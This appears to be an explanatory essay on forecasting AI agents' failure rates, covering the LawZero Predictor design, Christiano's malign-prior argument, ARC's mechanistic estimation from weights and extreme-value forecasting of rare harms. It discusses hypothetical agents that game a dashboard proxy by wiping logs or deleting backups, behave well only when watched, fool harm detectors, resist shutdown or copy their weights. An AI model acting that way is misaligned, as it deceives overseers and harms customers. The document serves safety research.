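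Training does find shortcuts. Liu and colleagues trained transformers with up to 16 layers on sequences of 100 inputs from 19 automata. For every automaton, the best of 20 attempts was more than 99% accurate on sequences outside its training data. Memorization can't explain this, because each network was trained on at most a million sequences, and even an automaton with two possible inputs has about 10³⁰ possible sequences of that length.

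The shortcuts were fragile, however. In Liu and colleagues' version of the alarm problem, half of the training inputs were presses, so most sequences had between 40 and 60 presses. When they changed the share of presses, accuracy fell, especially for totals that had been rare in training. The networks seemed to have learned which common totals were odd, rather than a general rule for telling odd from even. They also did badly on sequences longer than 100 inputs. Recurrent networks, which update a stored state one input at a time, made no mistakes in either test.

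Liu and colleagues fixed the transformers by training them to write down each intermediate state and to rely mostly on recent ones, but this made them simulate the automaton step by step. A shortcut can in principle be correct for every sequence of a given length, so the fragility comes from the particular shortcuts that training found. A laboratory that trains a predictor can't assume that training will find a more reliable one, and the most obvious repair would bring back the simulation the laboratory wanted to avoid.

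### Predicting orbits without gravity

Planetary motion is a clearer example of what a network might learn instead of a mechanism. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer with 109 million weights on 10 million simulated solar systems. It predicted the planets' next positions almost perfectly, even in solar systems outside its training data.

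They then trained the network a little further to predict the force on each planet, and had a program search for the formula that best described its answers. In Newton's law, the force depends on the two masses and the distance between them. The search found a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems, and none was Newton's. In one, the force depended only on the cosine of the cosine of a multiple of one mass. When they gave a comparison model the true masses, positions and velocities, the search recovered the correct law every time.

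Vafa and colleagues found something similar in the board game Othello. They trained networks to predict legal moves, then trained them further to reconstruct the board. The reconstructed boards were often wrong but still allowed exactly the right set of next moves. The networks tended to treat two different boards as the same if they allowed the same moves. They learned this coarse-graining by themselves, and it suits the task they were first trained on. It would not meet the commuting condition, since two boards with the same legal moves now can have different ones a turn later. The networks also predicted later moves well, so they must have kept more information somewhere.

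The orbit result depends partly on how the network received its data. Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, point out that Vafa's team divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and gave each bin its own label, so neighboring positions started out as unrelated symbols. The trained network had only a rough map of space for working out distances. Liu's team switched to ordinary coordinates, added noise during training, and then varied how much of the past the network could see.

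| | Sees the last 100 positions | Sees the last 2 positions |
|---|---|---|
| How well its internal values encode the orbit's shape | 0.998 | About 0.9 |
| How well its internal values encode the force | About 0.9 | 0.999 |
| Long-range predictions | More accurate | Less accurate |

A score of 1 would mean that a simple formula could calculate the quantity exactly from the network's internal values. Given 100 positions, the network apparently fitted an ellipse to the orbit and continued the curve, as the astronomer Johannes Kepler did. Given only two positions, it calculated the force and used it to find the next position, which is much closer to simulating the planet.

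This suggests that a laboratory has some influence over which kind of predictor it gets. Training a network to predict an agent's next action from its current state pushes the network to learn how the agent thinks. A network trained to predict a failure rate from summaries of many jobs can often do well by extending a curve. In the orbit experiment, extending the curve was also the more accurate method.

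The curve is likely to predict less accurately in new conditions. An ellipse is what gravity produces when one planet orbits one star. If a second star passed nearby, the planet would leave its ellipse, but the law of gravity would still hold, and a network that used the law could include the new star. Liu and colleagues expect curve-fitting networks to fail in such cases, though they didn't test this. Similarly, if agents with the dashboard proxy have always failed in about 5% of jobs, that rate may reflect how often their dashboards were wrong and how good the agents were at finding harmful shortcuts. A predictor that learned only the 5% rate would miss the effect of a change in either. The weather model that trained without strong cyclones failed in a similar way.

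A predictor can handle some of these changes without simulating the agent, by learning a broader regularity. If its training data included dashboards with many different error rates, it could learn how failures depend on the error rate. This works only for changes that resemble variation in the training data.

### Cheap theories and costly agents

In the 2025 paper, Bengio and colleagues argue that a predictor with limited computing power will tend to favor coarse theories. The predictor uses its own network to estimate each theory's likelihood, and those estimates are poor when a theory takes a lot of computing to apply.

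Suppose a detailed theory implies exactly one of 1,000 possible outcomes, but the network can't compute which. At best, it can spread the probability evenly, giving the outcome that occurs 0.001. A coarse theory that narrows the possibilities to ten with little computation gives that outcome 0.1. Each such observation multiplies the odds of the coarse theory over the detailed one by 100, even if the detailed one is true.

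The equations of quantum physics cover all molecules, but using them directly on a large molecule takes far too much computing, so chemists use approximate theories that are less general and need much less computing. For larger living systems, even chemistry takes too much computing, and biologists use concepts that predict only more abstract properties. A predictor that learned similar approximations for agents might describe them by their goals and training data and leave out their individual thoughts.

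The analogy assumes that a good coarse theory exists. Chemistry works because many details of a molecule's quantum state make little difference to how it reacts. A predictor with limited computing power has a reason to look for a similar theory of agents, but there may not be one.

Suppose a server agent deletes backups in half of its jobs, and only its full chain of reasoning shows which half. A coarse theory gives each deletion a probability of 0.5. A theory that follows the agent's reasoning might be right 99% of the time, which would save about 0.92 bits per job. Over 100 jobs, that would offset a description 92 bits longer. If the predictor lacks the compute to follow the reasoning, the detailed theory predicts no better than the coarse one, so the shorter coarse theory is preferred. The predictor then can't identify which jobs will end in deletion, but it still has the correct rate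 of 50%, which is all the laboratory asked for.

The result is less helpful if the failure rate depends on one piece of reasoning. Suppose the agent will fail in 5% of jobs if it works out that wiping the logs resets the dashboard, and in 0.1% if it doesn't. A predictor that can't follow the agent's thinking might assign the two cases equal probability and forecast about 2.6%. That would be an honest estimate, and the laboratory might change the training plan because of it, but the laboratory still wouldn't know whether the agent would fail in 5% of jobs or 0.1%.

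More computing power also weakens the argument. The predictor in Bengio and colleagues' design gets closer to the exact posterior as its computing power grows, which they present as an advantage. The exact posterior ignores how much computation a theory takes to use, so it would favor a detailed theory of the agent's reasoning whenever that theory fitted the data well enough. More computing power would therefore make the predictor both more accurate and more likely to simulate the agent. A laboratory could keep the predictor small, but its forecasts would then be less accurate for the agents that are hardest to predict.

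### The Predictor and the Explainer

In July 2026, LawZero released *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, which sets out a more detailed design and an argument for its safety. The main component, which Bengio and colleagues call the Predictor, answers the same kind of question as the inference machine in the 2025 proposal. Its training data records direct measurements as facts, but most text as claims made by particular sources. If an earlier agent wrote "I would never delete a backup", the Predictor would learn that the agent wrote this and judge separately whether it was true. This is a sensible way to treat an agent that might be hiding its goal.

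For harder questions, a second trained component called the Explainer proposes intermediate statements that might help. The Predictor estimates how likely each statement is to be true, answers the original question under the different possibilities and averages the results. For example, the laboratory might ask whether an agent will do serious harm in more than one job per 100,000, and the Explainer might propose the statement "The agent has learned the dashboard proxy." If the Predictor gives this a probability of 0.3, and puts the chance of exceeding the limit at 0.8 if it is true and 0.05 if it is false, the answer is

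0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.05 ≈ 0.28

The laboratory can read the intermediate statements, which is an advantage over a network that returns only a number. The written part of the forecast is coarse if the statements concern goals, training data and error rates. But if they follow the agent's thoughts step by step, the Predictor is doing much the same thing as a language model that writes out those thoughts. The laboratory could tell the Explainer not to propose such statements, but this wouldn't reveal what happens inside the network between statements.

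Bengio and colleagues also want the Predictor to be at least as expressive as a language model. They describe how to recover a language model's predictions from it by querying the probability of each possible next word. By repeating this, someone could use the Predictor to write out a candidate's whole chain of thought.

### The safety bound

Bengio and colleagues say the posterior may contain a model of a malicious agent "without being one". A posterior has no preference about what happens when someone reads it. To preserve this property, Bengio and colleagues want training never to reward the Predictor for the effects of its answers, a condition they call consequence invariance. For example, developers couldn't choose between two versions of the Predictor by checking which led to better results after release.

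A Predictor that falls short of the exact posterior might still be dangerous. They define a dangerous Predictor as one whose answers, after a guardrail has withheld those that seem too risky, still raise the odds of a specified harm by more than a set limit. Their main theorem is

P(training produces a dangerous Predictor) ≤ C × R

All possible Predictors are grouped into bands with similar training loss. R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any band, measured among Predictors with random starting weights. C is the most that training can multiply the dangerous share within any band. If R is one in a trillion and C is 1,000, the probability is at most one in a billion. If C is a trillion, the bound is 1 and gives no protection.

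They expect R to be tiny because the harms they have in mind require many coordinated errors. In their example, a chatbot gradually harms 100 users, and the guardrail has to misjudge 100 turns of conversation with each user. If 1% of Predictors would make any given error, and the errors were independent, the share making all 10,000 would be 10^(−20,000). They expect C to be modest because training contains no signal that points toward the dangerous Predictors.

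The dangerous share in this example is small mainly because the errors are assumed to be independent. A Predictor that tends to underrate slow psychological harm might make all 10,000 errors for the same reason. The dangerous share could then be close to the share of Predictors with that one tendency, perhaps 1%. Bengio and colleagues say that the figure is only illustrative and that the theorem doesn't assume independence. But without that assumption, getting a number from the theorem requires estimates of R and C, and Bengio and colleagues accept that neither can be calculated directly in practice. Sampling would not help much with R, because almost no network with random weights predicts as well as a trained one. Finding many dangerous Predictors in one band would show that a proposed value of R is too low, but finding none wouldn't prove that the value is right.

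The proof is short, and its conclusion depends almost entirely on its assumptions. Besides small values of R and C, it assumes that the exact posterior is safe when used with the guardrail, and that nobody has designed the prior or the dataset to steer the answers. The paper lists what the process for separating facts from claims has to achieve, but gives no finished method. It only partly solves the problem of getting a network to report everything it has learned, since some of that knowledge may be impossible to put into words.

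LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), a summary published with the paper, says the paper's argument covers only the risk that the predictor develops hidden goals of its own. The argument doesn't cover deliberate misuse, isolated honest mistakes or larger agentic systems built around the predictor.

The argument also doesn't show that the Predictor avoids running the agents it models. The definition of danger concerns the effects of the Predictor's answers, so a Predictor that ran a candidate a million times inside its network and reported the correct failure rate would count as safe. If the simulated candidate lowered the reported rate, the answer would depart from the posterior, and the bound would apply if the effect was large enough. The argument could therefore give the server laboratory some reassurance about manipulation, but not about mindcrime.

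### Agents inside hypotheses

The theorem limits how far training can stray toward dangerous Predictors, and it assumes that the posterior is a good target. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, argued in 2016 that a posterior could itself be dangerous. He considered an ideal predictor that weighs every possible computer program by its length and its fit to the data. Some short programs describe a simple universe in which intelligent beings evolve. Those beings might work out that someone is using their universe to make predictions. They could then make the program's output match the data for long enough that the predictor gives it a lot of weight, and change the output when that would serve their goals.

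One reply is that a hidden agenda makes a theory longer. Suppose an honest theory and a deceptive one fit all the data equally well, but the deceptive one needs 10 extra bits to describe its agenda. Under the Scientist AI's prior, the deceptive theory is 2¹⁰ = 1,024 times less probable, and it stays that way as long as the two make the same predictions. If the honest theory then puts the chance of harm at 1% and the deceptive one puts it at zero, the weighted average is about 0.999%, so the deception would barely change the estimate.

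This reply works against a theory that is an honest theory with an agenda added. But the agenda is not part of the description of Christiano's programs. They specify only some simple laws and a starting point, and the beings work out the rest. Such a program might be shorter than an honest theory of the data. If it were 10 bits shorter, the same arithmetic would favor it by 1,024 to 1. Nobody knows which kind of program is shorter for realistic data.

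The limit on computing is a stronger reply for any predictor that someone could build. Running a universe until intelligent life appears would take far more computing than any laboratory has, and Bengio and colleagues argue that limited computing greatly disadvantages theories that need extra computation to explain the same data. The remaining concern is smaller agents that a network might learn during training because they help it predict, since those could need little computing to run.

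In *Safety from Honesty*, Bengio and colleagues also argue that a theory with a malicious agent in it would show up in the Predictor's explanations and raise its estimates of harm, making the guardrail more cautious. This is right when the theory describes an agent acting in the world, but not in Christiano's case, where the agent is part of the calculation that produces the estimate and can choose to make it low.

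Considering a theory's length and the computing power it needs does not rule out the agent that the server laboratory is most worried about. Any theory about the candidate has to describe it somehow, so no theory can leave the agent out entirely. The description can be as short as "it wants a green dashboard" or detailed enough to plan. If only the detailed description predicts the failure rate well, an accurate predictor with enough computing power will come to use it.

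## Estimating failure rates from a network's weights

Once the server laboratory has trained its candidate, it has the weights, which determine how the agent would respond to any input. The usual way to learn those responses is to run the agent on log files. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a research organization led by Paul Christiano, is trying to calculate an average over all possible inputs directly from the weights. It uses the method described earlier, which passes a probability distribution, rather than a particular log file, through the network layer by layer.

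### From one neuron to a rare event

ARC mostly studies multilayer perceptrons, or MLPs, which are among the simplest neural networks. Each layer takes weighted sums of the previous layer's values, then applies a fixed function to each sum. A common choice is max(z, 0), called ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with 0.

Let z follow the standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. Calculus then gives the average output without drawing a single value of z:

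mean of max(z, 0) = 1/√(2π) ≈ 0.399

The average of the squared output is 0.5, so the variance is 0.5 − 0.399² ≈ 0.341.

Mean propagation passes only averages from layer to layer. Covariance propagation also passes each neuron's variance and its covariance with every other neuron, which measures how far they rise and fall together. For example, one neuron might output max(z, 0) and another max(−z, 0), with a later neuron adding the two. If the two outputs were unrelated, their sum would have a variance of 0.682. But they are never positive at the same time, so their covariance is −0.159 and the true variance of the sum is 0.682 − 2 × 0.159, or about 0.363.

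Covariance propagation treats each layer's values as if they followed a bell curve, which is a poor approximation for rare events. Suppose 100 independent ReLU neurons feed into one that adds their outputs, and the network does something harmful if the total exceeds 60. The total has a mean of 39.9 and a standard deviation of 5.84, so 60 is 3.44 standard deviations above the mean. Under a bell curve, the chance of exceeding 60 would be about 0.0003. The real distribution has a longer right tail because each neuron's output can be large but never negative.

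Cumulants are numbers that describe the shape of a distribution. The first is the mean, the second is the variance, and the third is the average cubed distance from the mean, which measures this lopsidedness, or skew. Groups of variables have joint cumulants, written κ. The average of a product equals a sum over every way of splitting its variables into groups, where each term multiplies together the cumulants of the groups. For two variables this is

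E[XY] = κ(X)κ(Y) + κ(X, Y)

so κ(X, Y) is the covariance. For a bell curve, every cumulant above the second is zero, so the higher ones act as corrections to the bell curve. Cumulants of independent variables also add up. One ReLU neuron has a third cumulant of 0.326, so the total of 100 has 32.6. Dividing by the cube of the standard deviation gives a skew γ of about 0.164, and the corrected estimate is

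P(total > 60) ≈ Q(t) + (γ/6)(t² − 1)φ(t)

Here t is 3.44, Q(t) is the bell curve's estimate and φ(t) is the height of the curve at t, about 0.00106. The correction roughly doubles the estimate, to 0.0006.

| Event | Bell curve | With the third cumulant | True probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total above 45 | 19.1% | 18.9% | 18.9% |
| Total above 60 | 0.0003 | 0.0006 | 0.0007 |
| Total above 70 | 0.13 in a million | 0.6 in a million | 1.8 in a million |

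Skew makes almost no difference to the probability of the common event. For the rarest event, the bell curve's estimate is too low by a factor of about 14, and adding the third cumulant still leaves it too low by a factor of three. Estimating rarer events requires higher cumulants, which take a lot of computation. A layer of 256 neurons has 256 means and about 33,000 different variances and covariances, but 2.8 million third-order cumulants and 183 million fourth-order ones.

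### Three one-in-a-million conditions

Knowing how a network's parts relate can save far more computation than adding cumulants. ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) gives the example of a catastrophe that requires three conditions at once, each with a probability of one in a million. If the conditions are independent, the probability of a catastrophe is 10⁻¹⁸. Estimating that by random sampling would take about 10¹⁸ runs, while estimating each condition separately would take about three million.

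For the server agent, the conditions might be deleting a customer's records, deleting the backups and turning off the alerts. These could easily share a cause. If the agent does all three whenever it follows one particular plan, the probability of a catastrophe could be as high as one in a million, a trillion times the estimate. The laboratory would need to establish from the weights that the conditions are independent. Tests could not show this, because the combination might not appear in any feasible number of runs.

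### The matching sampling principle

ARC's research is based on the matching sampling principle, a conjecture that for every type of network there is a mechanistic estimator that does at least as well as random sampling when given a suitable explanation of a particular network's structure. More precisely, in about the time it takes to run the network 1/ε² times, the estimator must achieve a squared error no larger than ε² times the variance of the network's output.

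The explanation can be about as long as the list of weights. It would be written in a formal language for an algorithm to use, and people might not understand it at all. ARC requires the explanation to work on average over many related questions about the same network, so that it can't simply contain the answer. In a more practical version of the principle, a second algorithm builds the explanation alongside training and takes about as long as training.

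ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic". ARC researcher Mike Winer writes in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026) that a mechanistic method never assumes that unseen behavior resembles behavior already seen. It has to deduce an average from the network's structure. This also applies to the network's parts, so the method can't assume that two neurons are correlated just because they were correlated on 100 examples.

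ARC gives an example of how strict this is. A network outputs 1 or 0 for each possible input. A crude analysis of its structure suggests that the average output is 0, but the network outputs 1 on all 100 inputs that the estimator checks. Sampling would give an estimate of about 1. A mechanistic estimator would change its estimate only for the 100 inputs it checked, so with 30-bit inputs its estimate of the average would be 100 in 2³⁰, or about one in ten million. ARC expects that if the network does always output 1, there is a short explanation of why, and that the estimator would give the right answer once it had that explanation.

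If 1 meant serious harm, a laboratory that relied on the mechanistic estimate would be making a terrible mistake. Such estimates can be far too low when the explanation leaves something out, so it makes sense to compare them with ordinary tests, even if the method improves greatly.

The strictness is useful against an agent that behaves well when someone is watching. Sampling fails on such an agent because its behavior in tests doesn't resemble its behavior on customers' jobs. Winer describes the aim as breaking a large and frightening object into pieces that can't conspire. Looking at single neurons is not enough, since a deceptive plan would depend on interactions among many neurons. The pieces must be simple, and an analyst must have no reason to expect their errors to be correlated.

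In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano (2026) bases his confidence in the principle on the history of mathematics and physics, where people have nearly always found explanations for the surprising results of calculations. He thinks trained networks are more complicated but not different in kind. He is less confident that finding an explanation will be about as easy as training the network, and puts the chance of that below 50%. The history is weaker evidence here, because people found both those surprises and their explanations by hand, and nobody has yet explained a behavior that took billions of weights to produce.

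### Results for random networks

ARC first studied trained networks. In a 2025 talk, *Low probability estimation*, ARC's Jacob Hilton describes a 2024 study of rare outputs from small language models with one to four layers. Methods that used the models' internals beat plain sampling, but the best of them also ran the models on inputs chosen to make the rare output more likely. ARC then moved to networks with random weights, where it could prove how accurate its methods were.

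Wu, Lecomte and colleagues reported the main result so far in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (May 2026). They gave random weights to networks with 4 hidden layers of 256 neurons and estimated the average of each output over normally distributed inputs. For comparison, they found the true averages by running about 17 billion inputs.

The method passes cumulants through the network. The cumulants of a weighted sum follow exactly from those of its terms. At each ReLU, the method replaces the function with a polynomial that fits it closely around the neuron's estimated mean and variance.

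In a wide random network, different neurons are only weakly related, so the method can drop small terms that link them. A neuron's relation to itself stays strong however wide the network is, so the method has to calculate the terms for that relation more carefully. Without this more careful calculation and a related refinement, the error stopped falling as the networks got wider.

In theory, sampling needs time proportional to n²/ε² to reach a squared error of about ε² in a network n neurons wide, while the best version of ARC's method needs time proportional only to n/ε². The proof assumes a fixed number of layers, a small target error, and a polynomial in place of ReLU, but the experiments used ReLU and gave similar results. According to ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, in some cases the method matched sampling's error using less than a hundredth of the arithmetic.

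The advantage was larger for rare events. Wu and colleagues changed the last step so that a network output 1 if a value exceeded 3, and 0 otherwise. They gave their third-order method about as much computation as 5,695 runs of the network. With that many runs, sampling is worse than always guessing zero for any probability below about one in 5,700. The third-order method had a typical error under 30% for probabilities a hundred times lower, around one in 570,000. It remained more accurate than the other methods they tried until probabilities were almost 10,000 times lower than one in 5,700.

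Similar accuracy would be more than enough for the server laboratory to distinguish a failure rate of one in 100,000 from one in 1,000, with a small fraction of the computation needed for the 300,000 runs that random testing would take. These figures are for arithmetic operations, but on real hardware ARC's programs are often slower than sampling because nobody has optimized them.

### Deeper networks

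Each layer adds some error to the estimated distribution, and that error carries into the next layer's estimate. With 2 hidden layers, the best versions of ARC's method beat sampling by a factor of about 1,000. With 4 layers the factor was between 10 and 100, and with 8 layers the fourth-order version did worse than sampling. Wu and colleagues conjecture that the squared error grows like (L/n)ᴷ, where L is the number of hidden layers, n is the width and K is the highest cumulant order.

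ARC then launched a public contest with the competition platform AIcrowd to find better methods. Entrants could use any method, including sampling. The networks in the first main phase had 32 hidden layers of 256 neurons. AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* (2026) reports that the best methods in that phase tended to be variations of sampling. The organizers made the networks wider and shallower for the second phase, with 16 layers of 1,024 neurons, partly to give cumulant methods a better chance.

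*A technique census of Phase 1* (2026), a survey by a participant, collects measurements of what went wrong. The gain from ARC's third-order method fell from a factor of 46 at 4 layers to 1.3 at 32. The fourth-order method crashed at 32 layers because it needed more than 122 gigabytes of memory. Much of the trouble came from neurons whose inputs were close to zero, where ReLU bends. In deeper layers, these neurons increasingly crossed the bend together, which a method that treats them separately can't represent.

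Depth may be a smaller obstacle for large models than these results suggest, since depth matters relative to width if the conjecture is right. OpenAI's GPT-3, from 2020, had 96 layers and a width of 12,288, which is half the depth-to-width ratio of a network with 4 layers of width 256. The comparison is limited, though, because GPT-3 was a trained model and not a random MLP.

### Trained networks

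ARC's method works on random networks because their low-order cumulants contain most of the information the estimate needs. Training can make a few high-order relations important, such as a combination of ten neurons that triggers a deletion. A method that stops at the third order would miss that combination. ARC compares its work to a proof by induction, in which random networks are the base case and the missing step is to update the estimate after each change that training makes to the weights. So far, ARC has made progress on this step mainly for networks with one very wide hidden layer, where only the final set of weights is trained.

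ARC's *AlgZoo* (2026), a collection of trained networks with between 8 and 1,408 parameters (weights), shows how much work remains. One family of these networks is trained to identify the second-largest number in a sequence.

| Parameters | Length of sequence | Accuracy | ARC's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | Wrong about once in 13,000 | Full explanation, far cheaper than sampling |
| 32 | 3 | 98.5% | More or less full explanation, about as efficient as sampling |
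| 432 | 10 | 95.3% | Partial explanation, no competitive estimate |

The smallest network chooses between two numbers, so its answer should switch exactly where they are equal. ReLU divides the possible inputs into six regions, and the network follows a linear formula within each. ARC examined all six and found that the network is always right in four. In the other two, the weights it gives the two numbers differ by about one part in 2,048, so its answer switches slightly too early or too late. The inputs between where the answer should switch and where it does make up about 1 in 2π × 2,048 of all inputs, or one in 13,000, which closely matches the measured error rate. Sampling would need tens of thousands of runs to estimate that rate as well.

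The number of regions grows exponentially with depth, so this approach fails for the network with 432 parameters. ARC found that several of the network's neurons track the largest number so far, or the largest with one position left out. But most of the remaining neurons have dense connections, and ARC could not turn its partial understanding into a good estimate of the network's accuracy. ARC says that matching sampling on this network would be a major research breakthrough.

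In a discussion of *Returning to ARC*, one commenter says that a tool called ATLAS has solved this problem. A summary of the tool gives an accuracy of 0.953019, identical to the figure from random sampling. This match is a reason for doubt, because even a million random samples would usually miss the true accuracy by about 0.0002. It suggests that the tool sorted the sample's errors by cause rather than independently predicting how many there would be. Christiano writes in the same discussion that ARC can't yet explain even the simplest networks to its own standard, and that explaining the AlgZoo models would be a huge milestone.

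Other recent work has used a network's weights to forecast its structure. Henry (2026), in *The Weights Already Know*, trained 1,569 networks similar to those in ARC's contest. In 240 networks that had learned to sort inputs into C classes, the first layer always had exactly C − 1 significant dimensions. Henry's work gives researchers trained networks to compare with random ones, and they can find the C − 1 pattern without running the network. But the pattern describes the task a network learned, and two networks with the same number of significant dimensions could fail at very different rates.

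No one can yet estimate a large model's failure rate from its weights. Christiano points out that nobody can analyze the weights of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 to predict how often it will solve a simple type of mathematics problem. He gives ARC about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before AI systems outperform its researchers at their own work.

### What the laboratory would have to supply

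Even a perfect version of the method needs the candidate's weights, so the laboratory couldn't use it to choose between training plans. The server agent learns by attempting practice jobs, so it has usually run many times by the time the weights exist. The method could still replace safety testing and give a warning partway through training.

ARC hopes eventually to train networks on its estimates directly, without running them on examples. Wu and colleagues tried this on a small scale, training a network 8 neurons wide to imitate a random network 16 neurons wide by adjusting its weights to reduce an estimated error. This worked, though slightly less efficiently than ordinary training. A laboratory that could train an agent this way might reduce the chance of a rare disaster that never came up in practice jobs, and might not have to run the agent until it was ready to use.

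The weights alone may not be enough. Most cryptographers believe a program can be scrambled so that nobody can efficiently learn more from its code than from running it. In the worst case, someone could have scrambled a network's weights this way, and ARC's methods would then fail. Winer says ARC plans to avoid this problem by watching training and recording each new piece of structure as it forms. The server laboratory could do that for an agent it trains itself, but not for one it receives already trained from another company.

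The calculation also needs the distribution of the inputs. ARC's networks receive normally distributed numbers, but the server agent reads log files and customers' messages, whose distribution has no known formula. Winer accepts that the laboratory would have to learn it from examples. He argues that this is safe because nobody has optimized the world's log files to look harmless, whereas training has optimized the agent to look good to its developers. This argument is reasonable for ordinary customers' messages, but it doesn't apply to messages that attackers write to make the agent fail, or to log files that the agent itself has written.

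Finally, the laboratory needs a precise definition of harm. ARC imagines a detector, probably another AI system, that takes the agent's output and returns 1 for a catastrophe and 0 otherwise. The calculation would pass the distribution through the agent and then through the detector. If the agent can fool the detector, the estimate will be too low even if the rest of the calculation is accurate. Another commenter on *Returning to ARC* objects that the weights can't determine what counts as harm, because the same action can be right or wrong depending on what people wanted. For the server agent, deleting records is harmful unless the customer asked for it, so the detector would need both the customer's request and the agent's command as input.

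### Whether the calculation runs the agent

By Chalmers's test, ARC's May 2026 algorithm almost certainly doesn't run the network when the inputs vary widely, because it has no place to enter an individual input. The millions of cumulants it tracks describe how values vary across all the inputs.

Other mechanistic estimators might run the network. ARC describes a network with 100 input bits in which only the first ten affect the output. By chance, the network outputs 1 for 49% of the 1,024 possible combinations of those ten bits. No explanation could predict that figure, so the estimator has to try all 1,024. ARC counts this as mechanistic because the estimator makes no assumption about cases it hasn't checked. ARC even allows an estimator to choose at random which cases to check.

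A laboratory that wants to avoid instantiating its candidate would therefore need a stricter rule than ARC's. It could forbid the estimator from computing the agent's response to any complete input, though this would make some failure rates impossible to estimate accurately. ARC aims to get better estimates for the same amount of computation, and some of its methods avoid instantiation as a side effect.

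### Agents that act over many steps

These results all concern a network that takes one input and gives one output. The server agent instead produces a token, adds it to its input and runs the same network again, up to 100,000 times in a job. If the network has 100 layers, a job is like a single pass through 10 million layers that reuse the same 100 sets of weights.

ARC expects this repetition to be much harder to handle than depth alone. Recurrent networks also reuse their weights at every step, and they can do any computation given enough steps and memory, so complicated structure can arise even when their weights are random. ARC has no method that matches sampling for recurrent networks. One version of the matching sampling principle would cover them, because it applies to any program that must stop within a million steps, but that version is still a conjecture.

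The earlier example of an agent that plans either to repair faults or to hide them shows why cumulants work poorly here. The agent had about a 0.48 chance of completing 50 steps without a violation. To calculate this from cumulants, the laboratory would set a variable for each step to 1 if the step has no violation and 0 if it does, then find the average of the product of all 50 variables. The general formula for that average includes cumulants up to the 50th order and has about 10⁴⁷ terms. Dropping the terms that connect different steps gives 0.005, the same wrong answer as averaging the two plans' violation rates.

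An explanation that identified the two plans would make the problem easy, because the estimator could treat each separately. Most of the work would be finding the plans among billions of weights without the example's labels.

The agent's actions also change what it sees next. If it restarts a server, the next log entries depend on how the server responds, so the calculation needs a model of the server as well as the agent's weights. Wu and colleagues mention a similar problem in chess, where their conjecture implies that someone could estimate how often one network beats another by reasoning about the rules and the networks' strategies, without having them play. Christiano expects a chess network to be about as hard to explain as a language model.

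Splitting the calculation into cases could also bring it closer to running the agent. Two plans describe the agent's thinking very coarsely. If the failure rate depends on ten yes-or-no questions, such as whether the agent notices that wiping the logs resets the dashboard, there are 1,024 combinations. An estimator that works through them all has to calculate what the agent would do next in each, and with every further split it averages over less of the agent's reasoning.

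## Forecasting from earlier runs, earlier models and training data

A laboratory that can't calculate a candidate model's failure rate from its weights can still extrapolate from records. It might run the candidate on a thousand jobs and estimate what would happen in a hundred thousand, or study earlier models or the training data. The table lists the methods in order of how much they require running the candidate.

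| Evidence for the forecast | What has to run | What the laboratory avoids |
|---|---|---|
| A sample of the candidate's jobs | The candidate, often thousands of times | Running it at the scale of real use |
| The candidate's results on short jobs | The candidate, briefly each time | Long jobs |
| Earlier and smaller models | Those models | The candidate |
| Training data | The model as it was before its last stage of training | The finished candidate |
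| A description of an experiment | Only the forecaster | The experiment and the candidate |

### From a thousand jobs to a hundred thousand

If an agent does no serious harm in 1,000 test jobs, the laboratory can be 95% confident only that its failure rate is below about 0.3%. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) get more information from a test of this size by estimating the probability of a harmful answer to each request, called the elicitation probability. A language model chooses each word at random according to probabilities it calculates, so it might answer the same request harmlessly 9,999 times and harmfully once. The researchers study how the highest elicitation probabilities grow as the number of requests increases.

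For the server agent, the method would work as follows:

1. For each of 1,000 test jobs, estimate the probability p that the agent does serious harm.
2. Convert each probability to a score, −log(−log p), which rises as p rises.
3. Take the ten highest scores and plot each against the logarithm of its rank, so that the top score stands for one job in 1,000, the second for two in 1,000, and so on.
4. Fit a straight line, extend it to one job in 100,000, and convert the score there back to a probability.

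The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that engineers use to estimate the worst flood in a century from a few decades of records. Under fairly general conditions, the highest values in a large sample follow one of three standard patterns, whatever the rest of the sample looks like. Jones and colleagues assume they follow the Gumbel distribution, one of the three, which makes the plot in step 3 close to a straight line.

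A straight line means that −log p shrinks by the same factor each time the number of jobs grows tenfold. Suppose the riskiest job in 100 has a one in a million (10⁻⁶) chance of serious harm, and the riskiest in 1,000 has a one in 10,000 (10⁻⁴) chance. Then −log p has fallen by a third, from 6 to 4, and the forecast is that it will fall by a third again with each further tenfold increase in jobs.

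| Number of jobs | Exponent | Chance of harm in the riskiest job |
|---|---|---|
| 100 (measured) | 6 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1,000 (measured) | 4 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 2.67 | 1 in 460 |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 1.78 | 1 in 60 |

The laboratory would learn that among 100,000 customers' jobs, one probably has about a 1 in 60 chance of disaster, even though the lab's own test almost certainly had no incidents.

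Jones and colleagues tried this on several of Anthropic's Claude models. They had a model write large sets of requests for information about 19 dangerous substances, then used 100 to 1,000 of them to forecast the results for 10,000 or more. In a second experiment, they wrote 100,000 system prompts, standing instructions that give a model a role such as medical assistant. Under each prompt, they asked multiple-choice questions in which one option meant seeking power, resisting shutdown or copying the model's weights elsewhere.

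They compared their method with a simpler one that fits a bell curve to all the scores, so ordinary requests largely determine its forecast for the worst ones. The table gives their average errors as factors, converted from the logarithmic scale they used.

| Quantity forecast | Error of the extreme-value method | Error of the bell curve |
|---|---|---|
| Harm probability of the worst request | 50 times | 250 times |
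| Share of requests above a risk threshold | 6 to 7 times | 2,000 to 11,000 times |
| Chance of at least one harmful answer | 20 times | 300 times |
| Share of system prompts that lead to a misaligned choice | 11 times | 13,000 times |

Although the average error was a factor of 50, 72% of the forecasts for the worst request were within a factor of ten. If both figures describe the same set of forecasts, the other 28% must have missed by a factor of thousands on average. The method is therefore usually informative but occasionally very wrong, partly because it relies on only ten data points. It tends to err in the safer direction, underestimating the worst request 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the bell curve.

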